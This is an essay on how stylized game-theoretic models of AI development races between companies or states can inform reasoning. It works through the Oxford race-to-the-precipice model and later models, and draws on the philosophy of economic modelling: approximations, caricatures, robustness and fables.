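# Stylized models of AI races as fables, caricatures and how-possibly explanations

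## What a stylized model is, and one model of an AI race in full

An AI race model is a small mathematical model of several developers competing to build a powerful AI system first. Taking care slows any developer down, so one that takes less care is more likely to finish first, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone. Researchers use such models to study how the danger changes with factors such as the number of competitors, how much they would hate to see one another win, and how much they know about one another's progress.

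The competitors can be companies or states. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms and ask when profit-seeking rivals would slow down without a government forcing them to. They start from a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two great powers and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost everything) would be in each power's own interest. They credit the first formal account of such a race to *Racing to the Precipice*, a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

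These are all stylized models, or toy models: small formal models whose assumptions are known to be false of the real situation they are meant to help us think about, called the target. The 2013 Oxford report assumes that AI teams are alike in everything but one number, and that a team's skill minus its caution determines its place in the race. Presumably nobody involved believed either assumption, but the report draws conclusions about danger from them.

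### A story with a specified structure

Models of AI races make assumptions that are false of real developers, so it is fair to ask how the models could teach anybody about them. Economists have faced this question for much longer than AI researchers have, because the standard models of a competitive economy contain perfectly rational people with perfect information. In *Economic Models*, the philosopher Gibbard and the economist Varian (1978) considered the suspicion that such models are mere exercises in mathematics. They thought the usual complaint, that a model is "unrealistic", was too vague to answer, because a model may fit one situation well and another badly. So they asked how a model can help someone understand a situation when its assumptions, *as applied to that situation*, are false.

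They define a model as "a story with a specified structure". The structure is the logical and mathematical form of the assumptions, with no meaning attached to the symbols. In a model of an AI race, the structure might be that each of n choosers is given a random number from the same interval and picks a second number between 0 and 1, and the chooser with the largest difference between the two wins. In the story, the random numbers are the abilities of research teams, the chosen numbers are their precautions, and winning means building the first AI. The story can be vague about what ability or precaution amounts to, but the structure has to be exact enough to prove things with.

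If two models share a structure but differ in their story, a theorem proved for one also holds for the other. Race models often share a structure in this way. Armstrong and colleagues say their model also fits other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the structure, generalise one part of it, and apply it to two states and a dangerous military technology such as a biological weapon. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tell a story about firms that might promise in advance to give away part of an enormous profit.

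A model in this sense is not about any particular firm or state, and Gibbard and Varian conclude that its statements are neither true nor false. They become true or false only when somebody applies the model by specifying which real things its terms stand for. For example, the economist's theory of the firm is a model. It becomes an applied model when somebody specifies that the firm is General Motors, the product is the cars it makes and the prices are the prices of those cars. The applied model can be close to the truth or far from it.

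Emery-Xu and colleagues take this step when they apply their model to the space race. The two states represent the United States and the Soviet Union, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 represents the moment when both sides learned how close they were. The American government, which had let its own satellite project slip, then made it a priority again and launched a satellite four months after the Soviets. A historian can dispute these claims. Gibbard and Varian would call this a casual application because it relies on ordinary observation without measuring anything.

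Most of the Oxford model's assumptions are false for the leading AI companies of 2026. The companies did not get their abilities by independent draws from one interval. They revise their precautions from month to month, they differ in how much they would mind losing and to whom, and even a company that was going to lose the race could cause a disaster.

On Gibbard and Varian's account, any model can at least be used to deduce what would happen if its assumptions were true. The answer is obviously useful if the assumptions are true, or nearly so. They call a model used in this way an approximation, and they divide the reasoning behind it into two parts. The first is the mathematical claim that if the assumptions held exactly, the conclusions would too. The second is the hypothesis that the assumptions are close enough to the truth to bring the conclusions close to the truth as well. No argument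 inside the model can support this hypothesis. It needs evidence about the target, or a second model with better assumptions that gives much the same result.

On one reading, which Gibbard and Varian discuss, the economist Milton Friedman wanted to judge an applied model by its conclusions and disregard its assumptions. They reply that people use models to reason about situations that have not arisen yet, and that nobody could trust such reasoning unless the accuracy of a model's assumptions had some bearing on the accuracy of its conclusions. This reply is especially strong for AI races. Nobody has seen a race to transformative AI finish, so there is no record of correct conclusions by which to judge a model. Any support for a race model must therefore come from its assumptions, or from a use of models that does not need the assumptions to be nearly true, such as the deliberate distortion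 that Gibbard and Varian call a caricature.

### Five claims in one sentence

The best-known result of the Oxford report is that more information raises the danger. This can be read as at least five different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

Read as a theorem, the sentence means that in every game with a given set of rules, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is higher when the teams know one specified thing than when they know another. A proof is enough to establish this, and no fact about any AI laboratory could count against it, since the theorem is not about laboratories.

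An existence proof is also a theorem, but it establishes only that at least one set of assumptions yields a given outcome, so a single worked case is enough. Here it would show that in some possible race, informed teams take greater risks than ignorant ones. That would refute the claim that openness between rivals must, as a matter of logic, make them safer. It would not show how common such races are among the possible ones, or whether the actual race is one of them.

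Economists often use models to derive comparative statics, which are results about how a model's outcome changes when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. One example is that more hostility between the teams raises the risk. The range of parameters or assumptions within which such a result holds is its scope condition. Scope conditions matter a good deal in this subject because the same change can raise the risk in one range and lower it in another, and a short summary has no room for both.

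A claim about a tendency is a claim about the world. Morgan and Knuuttila (2008), in *Models and Modelling in Economics*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that disturbing factors always accompany the causes an economist studies, so the laws of economics could only be laws about tendencies. In this sense, the claim is that knowledge of rivals' progress pushes real developers towards less caution, even if something else pushes back harder. It can be true even if openness makes the world safer on balance. This also makes it hard to test, because if the expected effect does not appear, the tendency may still have existed but been outweighed.

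A forecast is a claim about what will happen in a named real situation, or how probable it is. An example is "If the three leading laboratories publish their internal results next year, the probability of a catastrophe will rise." To assert this, someone would have to know whether publishing tends to raise or lower that probability, how strong the tendency is, and what else will affect the probability next year.

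A model can contain numbers and calendar dates without being a forecast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories race through the last stretch of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen it to 69. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed are both inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then fits the strength of the competition to match. Gan says that the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the risk. The paper gives a calibrated answer to a "what would happen if" question, which a reader could turn into a forecast only by adding the claim that the inputs are right.

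### The race to the precipice

The Oxford model is short enough to present in full, so readers can check which of the five claims it supports. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) republished it in *AI and Society* and added a sentence to the abstract that makes its lessons depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which stands for how fast it could build an AI if it took no precautions. Each capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and independent of the others. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

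The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s, the team's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions do not affect the outcome. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and is the same for every pair. A team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Bova and colleagues explain that at e = 0.4, a team regards another team's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

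The parameter μ sets how much skill matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. Score is capability minus safety, so the model measures both in the same unit. One unit is the amount a team's score drops when it goes from no precautions to complete safety. If μ is 5, a very able team can take every precaution and still beat a mediocre team that takes none. If μ is 0.1, ability hardly matters and the team that cuts the most precautions wins.

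To find out what the teams will choose, the report looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who each have a favourite coffee shop but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. They add that the analysis identifies combinations that would be stable once reached, without predicting what the other player will do. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach their equilibrium by each cutting safety a little, seeing that the others have done the same, and cutting again.

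The calculation depends on what the teams know when they choose, and the report works out three cases.

#### Nobody knows any capability

In the first case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The report defends this odd-sounding assumption by observing that AI groups know what money and talent they have, but not how hard AI is or which route leads to it. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

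If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival winning with the same level of safety is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of a rival gains it es. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

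#### Each team knows its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can base its safety level on x, so it now chooses a rule s(x) instead of a single number. Bova and colleagues identify the solution as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each team's rule is best for it on average across all the rivals it might face.

The report assumes that more capable teams have higher scores, so the most capable team always wins. (Emery-Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their more general model.) A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals fall below x, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). The reasoning about a small cut in safety is the same as before, except that the cut moves a team past more rivals than it otherwise would. This is because more capable teams use part of their advantage for safety, which makes scores closer together than capabilities. Balancing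 the gain and loss from the cut gives the rule s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and full enmity, this means a team's safety is half its capability. In general, weaker teams are more reckless. A weak team knows it will probably lose, and its risk matters only if it wins, so it loses little by taking more risk.

#### Everybody knows everything

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the lead Δ of the most capable team over the runner-up. Suppose the leader picks safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to go below s − Δ, so its payoff from overtaking is at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Staying behind is at least as good when s is no higher than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader that is ahead by e or more can choose complete safety.

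If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up half of 0.4, which is also 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same level of safety for the leader in a limiting case of their own model, where the better performer wins for certain. They also give the runner-up's choice, (1 − e)Δ/e. In the example this is 0.2, the level at which the runner-up would win if the leader chose any s above 0.4.

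### What the formulas give

The report calculates the overall probability of disaster by averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities that could be drawn at random. Each case has one formula for low μ and another for high μ, and the boundary between them is the value of μ at which some winners begin to choose complete safety.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster, low μ | Probability of disaster, high μ |
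|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Own capability only (private) | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en − e + 1)), for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n+1)μ^n) |
| All capabilities (public) | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)), for μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n+1)μ^n) |

As μ approaches 0, every one of the low-μ risks approaches 1. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions, and disaster is then practically certain even though every team ranks it as the worst outcome. This is an existence proof in the strict sense, and a rather striking one, because it requires neither malice nor any mistake about the risk. Throughout the model, raising μ never increases the risk, and neither does lowering e.

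The effects of information and of the number of teams are less simple and have to be worked out with numbers. The figures below come from putting values into the formulas.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
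| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

With two teams at full enmity and μ = 1.5, the risk rises from 25% to 50% when the teams learn about themselves, and to 51.9% when they also learn about each other. At the same enmity but with μ below 1, learning about each other adds no risk, because the private and public formulas are then the same.

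The teams suffer from this too. At full enmity, a team's expected payoff is its even chance of winning times the winner's safety, which comes to 0.375 with no information and 0.25 with private information. If both teams could bind themselves to complete safety, each would expect 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, and think teams with less enmity would reach them more easily.

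When enmity falls to 0.5 and μ to 0.4, ignorance is still safest, with a 60% risk. The risk is 82.2% with private information and 73.3% with public information, so teams that know their own strength become safer when they also learn their rivals' strength. The body of the report describes this reversal at low μ and low enmity, but the abstract omits it.

If μ is below e, so that both low-μ formulas apply, a line of algebra shows that public information is safer than private information for every enmity below 1. For two teams at e = 0.5, public information remains safer until μ reaches 5/3, where both risks are 27%. At that level of enmity, public information makes a two-team race more dangerous only if the race is already comparatively safe.

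Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of teams learning about their rivals. Teams compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety hard if they discover that they are close. Which effect dominates depends on e and μ, and the formulas show how.

At moderate enmity, a runner-up would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a system that is likely to fail. A leader who knows the size of its lead can therefore be more careful, and at e = 0.5 it can choose two units of safety for each unit of lead. A team that knows only its own capability has to guard against rivals who may be right behind it. With two teams, it chooses only two thirds of a unit of safety for each unit of capability. When μ is low, every team has little capability, and guarding against rivals means giving up a lot of safety.

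At high μ the comparison reverses. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, a privately informed team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. The winner therefore takes risks only if both teams are that weak, which happens 9% of the time. Under public information, the winner takes risks whenever the two teams are within 0.5 of each other, whether they are weak or strong, which happens 19% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues argue more generally that as μ grows, risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n under private information but only in proportion to 1/μ under public information. They would therefore encourage teams to share more where capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep what they know secret where either is higher.

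The claim that "more information raises the danger" covers two different results in this model. Telling teams with no information about their own capability never lowers the risk, whatever the parameters. Telling them about their rivals' capability as well may raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Real developers surely know something about their own abilities, so the second result, which compares private with public information, is mostly the relevant one for them. The direction of that effect depends on e and μ, which nobody has measured.

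Changing the number of teams has similar effects. With no information or public information, extra teams never make the race safer and can make it much more dangerous. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the no-information race from zero to 60%. With private information, the effect depends on μ. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% at μ = 5.

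More competition makes each privately informed team more reckless. At e = 0.5, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of about 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. But the most capable team wins, and the best of five teams is likely to be more capable, and so more careful, than the best of two. At μ = 5, there is a 9% chance that two competing teams both fall in the capability range where they take risks, and the average risk when they do is a third. With five teams that range is twice as wide, but the chance that all five fall in it is only about 8%, and the average risk when they do is a sixth. The two-team and five-team risks are equal, at about 5%, when μ is about 3.8. At this level of enmity, the extra teams therefore reduce the risk only when the two-team risk is already below about 5%.

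Armstrong and colleagues report this reversal too, but they are wary of acting on it. They think the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure the separated teams forgot how capable the others were.

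## Caricatures and the test of robustness

The Oxford model's assumptions are too far from the truth for it to serve as an approximation, which distorts a situation as little as possible while staying simple enough to solve. But Gibbard and Varian describe another kind of false model, which they call a caricature. Modelers who build a caricature distort the situation deliberately, to isolate the effect of one factor or to test whether a conclusion survives the distortion.

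### Why a closer fit can explain less

One of Gibbard and Varian's examples comes from the economist Michael Spence. An employer may ask for a college degree because college teaches useful skills, or because people who can finish a degree tend to do the job well. To the extent that the second reason applies, students may spend years proving their ability without getting any better at the work. Presumably both reasons operate at once. Spence wanted to study the second, so he started with a model in which education adds nothing to productivity.

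Spence's model assumes that students learn no skills in college, though he did not believe this or even think it was the best approximation for its degree of simplicity. If graduates still earn more in the model, their extra pay cannot come from skills learned there. A model in which college teaches a realistic amount would fit real wages better, but it would be harder to tell how much of the extra pay came from skills and how much from signaling. Gibbard and Varian argue more generally that a model that gives a feature roughly its real importance may hide that feature's effects.

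They find support for this in how economists work. If economists only wanted good approximations, their models should get steadily more complicated as their techniques improve. Instead, an economist who notices a neglected feature of the world will often build a new, simple model around it rather than add it to the existing one.

Nobody can defend a caricature's conclusions by saying that its assumptions are nearly true. Gibbard and Varian offer a different hypothesis, that the assumptions caricature real features of the situation and that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would survive a change of caricature. If both are true, the conclusion roughly describes a tendency of the real situation. The way to test robustness is to build models that distort the same feature in quite different ways. For example, the standard model of a firm exaggerates how good managers are at maximising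 profit. In some evolutionary models, firms make mistakes and the fittest survive, and in the long run the industry behaves much like one made up of perfect maximisers.

### Three lessons inside the Oxford model

The Oxford model is a reasonable caricature of rivalry. Its teams differ only in ability, and their only reason to be careless is to get ahead of each other. Its lessons are that more enmity, more teams and more information each raise the danger.

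The easiest test is to vary the model's own settings. The lesson about enmity holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. With two teams and μ = 1, as enmity falls towards zero, the risk also falls towards zero if the teams know neither team's capability or both, but only towards a third if each team knows only its own. The lesson about the number of teams fails in some races where each team knows only its own capability, and the lesson about information holds only for what teams learn about themselves.

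Changing enmity or μ does not change the caricature, in which each team chooses once, at the same time as the others, and cannot respond to what they do. A lesson could hold for every value of enmity and μ and still depend on that simplification.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh keep the rivalry and the shared disaster and change most of the rest. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. Safety research sets a threshold that rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

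Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and then it can strike at any time. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not already, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety research catches up with it.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and this is the only harm the firms consider. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society.

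Fudenberg and Koh start with equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance at its speed. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, since by waiting they would give up too much growth and remain exposed to disaster in the meantime. A firm that is behind always races. The leader may wait for it at once, race a little further and then wait, or never wait.

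Which of these equilibria exist depends on the hazard, and the arithmetic is simplest when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. A firm that keeps to the threshold gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time compared with racing. Each unit it gives up lowers its profit growth by α − β if its rival slows down too, because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss, and by α if the rival races regardless. This gives two cutoffs, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

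| Constant hazard | In the example | If each firm sees the other's progress | If progress stays hidden for a time L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium; lasting pacing is not | No lasting pacing, however short L is |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Pacing is possible only if L is short enough |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium; constant racing is not | Pacing is possible for any L |

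Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but whether a firm should slow down depends on what it expects the other to do next. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and a leader at the threshold is 0.1 ahead of a rival who is racing to catch up. Racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its current profits. Waiting for the rival is worth 0.340 if the rival will keep racing after it draws level, and 0.370 if the rival will then slow down. Fudenberg and Koh give the first two figures, for a rising hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9, and the third follows from their formulas.

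In this model, a higher hazard, faster safety research and greater patience all favour pacing. Even at a low constant hazard of 0.4, firms that race forever will eventually suffer a disaster, but they discount the future so heavily that they prefer racing to slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms respond to the whole history of the race. Each firm can then pace as long as both have done so, and race forever if either stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing forever is at least as good for each firm as racing forever.

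### What hidden progress does

This threat works only if a firm finds out that its rival has broken the pact. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a case where each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it, and its rival can't see the model until then. A firm that breaks the pact can then race unseen for time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

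With the example's numbers and a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows pacing only if the delay, L, is at most about 0.61. After a delay that long, a cheating firm's lead makes its profits about 36% higher than they would be against a level rival. With a hazard of 0.6, L can be at most about 0.09. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators embedded in the companies.

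This is compatible with the claim that more information raises the danger, because the two results are about different kinds of information. In the Oxford model, a team learns about ability, which chance has fixed before anyone acts. This information changes how close the race looks, but each team chooses only once, so none can respond to another's choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no doubts about ability, because both have the same top speed and know where the race began. Each firm learns what its rival has been doing and can punish it.

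The conflict comes back when someone has to decide how open a real company should be. If the company publishes its internal results, its rivals learn how close the race is and whether the company has kept a promise to slow down. Knowing how close the race is may make them more or less careful, while knowing whether the company kept its promise makes a pact easier to sustain. Neither model includes both effects, so neither can show which is stronger. An embedded evaluator might separate the two effects by certifying that a company has kept to an agreed pace without revealing how capable its models are.

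Fudenberg and Koh's result is also limited by the assumption that the lag delays the use of a new AI model as well as its discovery, so the AI model endangers nobody while it stays inside the firm. But the report they cite on the gap between internal and public capabilities, from the evaluation organisation METR, is about risks from AI agents that companies deploy internally. A model of secrecy should presumably allow AI systems to be dangerous while they are hidden.

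Gan considers a third sense of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them work from one shared frontier. Because no laboratory can get ahead and each bears the full hazard that its research adds, they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Rivals in this model receive capability itself, whereas in the other two they only learn about each other. Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal, because releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

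These models caricature different features, so they are a poor test of the Oxford result that more information about rivals' abilities raises the danger. The closest thing to a proper test is the more general race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which developers also learn about each other's capabilities. There too, more information can raise or lower the danger, so the Oxford result does not hold as a general lesson about openness.

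### Enmity and numbers in the new models

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the parameter closest to enmity is β, the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. With a constant hazard, β appears only in the lower cutoff. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 in the example lowers that cutoff from 0.75 to 0.25, so pacing becomes possible at lower hazards. When each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's, the firms gain little by racing together and have more reason to stop.

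The Oxford model would lead one to expect the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams with less enmity would find it easier to reach agreements. Losing money to a competitor is not the same as hating to see it win, and a high β does not make a rival's success as bad as a disaster. But the comparison shows that the lesson about enmity may not carry over to a race in which developers can agree to hold back if their rivals do too.

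The lesson does carry over to Gan's model. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, and Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a laboratory to accept the delay. This "hurdle" is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. A larger prize raises the hurdle, so laboratories go faster when they have more to lose to a rival. With three laboratories, the hurdle is 8.3% a month in Gan's calibration, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

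The hurdle also rises with the number of laboratories, from 5.0% for two to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, with the other inputs held fixed. The share of computing power they put into research rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the most the model allows. But Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard, at a given research share, does not depend on the number of laboratories, so an extra competitor makes each laboratory responsible for a smaller part of the hazard.

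If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the part of the hurdle that comes from competing for the prize is highest at three laboratories and then falls, so adding a fourth or fifth can make each of them more careful. Total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five, though Gan found this numerically in the calibrated cases and has not proved it in general. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results don't show what happens when more join. Whether five laboratories are more dangerous than two when all take the same care depends partly on the technology, about which a theorist can only make assumptions.

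### Whether robustness is evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether we would have reason to believe a lesson even if it survived every change of caricature. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that we would. They divide a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the causes the modeller wants to make claims about, and the modeller hopes these assumptions are true. Galilean assumptions set aside other causes that are known or thought to matter. Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics work. In the Oxford model, the substantial assumption might be that care reduces speed, the Galilean assumption that no government intervenes, and the tractability assumption that every ability between 0 and μ is equally likely.

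If a result still follows when modellers replace one convenient false assumption with another, it is less likely to be a product of either. The biologist Richard Levins summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Kuorikoski and colleagues illustrate it with Paul Krugman's model, in which industry gathers in one region when economies of scale are large, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap. For convenience, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Other economists assumed linear transport costs, changed the consumers' preferences as well, and got the same result. The two assumptions about transport are false in different ways, but they share the true assumption that moving goods costs something.

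One objection is that agreement between false models may only reflect what the models have in common. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this objection from Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, and Robert Sugden, who bases inferences from models on their credibility, makes a similar one. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that comparing models teaches us only about models. But if someone trusts the substantial assumptions more than the convenient ones, learning that the result does not depend on the convenient ones gives them reason to trust it more. I think this is right, though the argument relies heavily on the substantial assumptions.

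Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. Their opponents attribute two main arguments to them. The first is that some false assumptions remain in every version of a model, so nobody can be sure that the shared core would produce the result without them. The second is that the versions are rarely independent, because modellers take alternative assumptions from the same standard set and choose ones that let them prove the theorem. One of Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue. It survives many changes of assumption, but fails if the bidders' valuations depend on one another.

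In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) answer that no one could ever remove all of a model's false assumptions, so every model would fail a standard that required this. They think the auction example shows robustness analysis working as intended, since it reveals that the theorem depends on an assumption known to be false. They also say they never meant robustness to replace empirical tests.

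They partly concede the point about the toolbox, agreeing that no amount of robustness analysis will bring a field closer to the real causes if it never questions its core assumptions. Changing the whole framework helps. Ecologists did this with the Volterra principle, which states that a poison that harms predators and prey alike will leave relatively more prey. The principle has been derived both from equations about whole populations and from simulations of individual animals, and the two methods need quite different false assumptions.

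Race models have not been tested that way here. In the Oxford model, Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's model, developers maximise an expected payoff, know exactly how the danger depends on their choices, and expect their rivals to know it too. Real developers disagree about how large the danger is, so a simulation of developers with conflicting beliefs would be a better test than another equilibrium model with a different profit formula.

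For now, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's description fits race models better. Changing the caricature has confirmed little, but it has uncovered conditions that the Oxford model's lessons depend on, such as whether rivals can respond to each other and whether an extra laboratory adds a hazard of its own. Kuorikoski and colleagues allow for such discoveries, saying that when a result breaks down, either a convenient assumption was producing it or the modellers have found a cause they had overlooked.

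They also accept that robustness would be worthless if the substantial assumptions had no empirical merit. The philosopher Russell Dancy made a related complaint in a 1978 comment printed alongside Gibbard and Varian's paper. He wrote that critics of mainstream economics already knew that models are approximate or selective, and that they objected to these particular models because they were "not selective but fictional". A caricature has to exaggerate a real feature, and getting the same result from several caricatures does not prove that the feature is real.

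Race models require that caution really does put a laboratory at a disadvantage. Gan reports an objection from inside the AI industry that a laboratory which slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. This is some evidence, but it comes from people with an interest in the matter and does not show how large the disadvantage is. The Oxford model's finishing line, after which the losers' precautions no longer matter, looks more like the fiction Dancy had in mind. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, and in it two firms can still end up racing when both would be better off pacing.

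## Fables, parables and the source of a model's lesson

Dancy meant "fictional" as a criticism, but the game theorist Rubinstein (2006) accepts the description and is rather proud of it. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, his presidential address to the Econometric Society, he said that "model" sounds more scientific than "fable" or "fairy tale", but that he doesn't see much difference between them.

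A fable takes place in an imaginary situation between fantasy and reality. It leaves out details that would distract from its point, which helps a reader notice something that is hard to see in real life, though anyone can dismiss it as unrealistic. Rubinstein thinks a good economic model works the same way. Its author starts from observations of the world, its scope is limited, and nobody should expect to test it. The Oxford model fits this description well. Its teams have no customers, staff or governments, so a reader can concentrate on how rivalry affects caution.

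### Absurd endings

Rubinstein thinks that theorists and tellers of fables face the same dilemmas. One dilemma is what to do when sensible assumptions lead to an absurd conclusion. His example is Adam in the Garden of Eden, who can pick apples but can't store them. Adam is impatient. If he has no apple today, he would give up two of tomorrow's to get one. If he has one today, he would give up one of tomorrow's to get a second.

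It follows that Adam prefers one apple today to one apple on each of the next two days. He would swap the later apple for a second one tomorrow, and then swap both of tomorrow's for one today. Each further day of delay doubles the number of daily apples he would give up for one apple now. With a delay of 17 days, the number is 131,072, or about 359 years' supply. Adam doesn't expect to live beyond 120, so he would rather have one apple now than an apple a day for life starting on day 18.

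Rubinstein then revises the model by giving Adam a separate self for each day, but it still produces absurd results. In one version, Adam never eats the apple in his hand, because Eve keeps promising him an extra one tomorrow if he waits. In another, he takes advice from a snake trained in game theory and follows an equilibrium in which he eats only every second day, though he could eat every day. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd conclusions when applied far from its original context.

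The Oxford model has an absurdity of its own, since the risk of disaster can stay near a third even when enmity almost vanishes. Suppose μ is 1 and two teams each value the other's success at 99% of their own. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is 34% if each team knows only its own capability and 1% if each also knows the other's. The 34% arises because the weakest teams take little care, slightly stronger teams then cut their own precautions to stay ahead of them, and so on up the scale.

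Rubinstein would not reject the model because of this absurd conclusion. In his view, the conclusion shows that the model gives unreasonable results in one context, but the model may still be interesting in others. A story about bitter rivals need not apply to near-allies, but anyone who accepts its lesson only for rivals needs a better reason than preferring one ending. Here the reason is that near-allies would talk to each other, while bitter rivals might not believe what they heard. That reason comes from knowledge about people that isn't in the model.

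### Sound advice and little to say

Another of Rubinstein's dilemmas is whether theorists have any right to give advice. He writes that he has "very little to say about the real world" and that very few models can support serious advice. On the same page, he says that readers come back from a fable with "some sound advice or a relevant argument". If models are fables and fables give sound advice, it is hard to see why theorists should have so little to offer.

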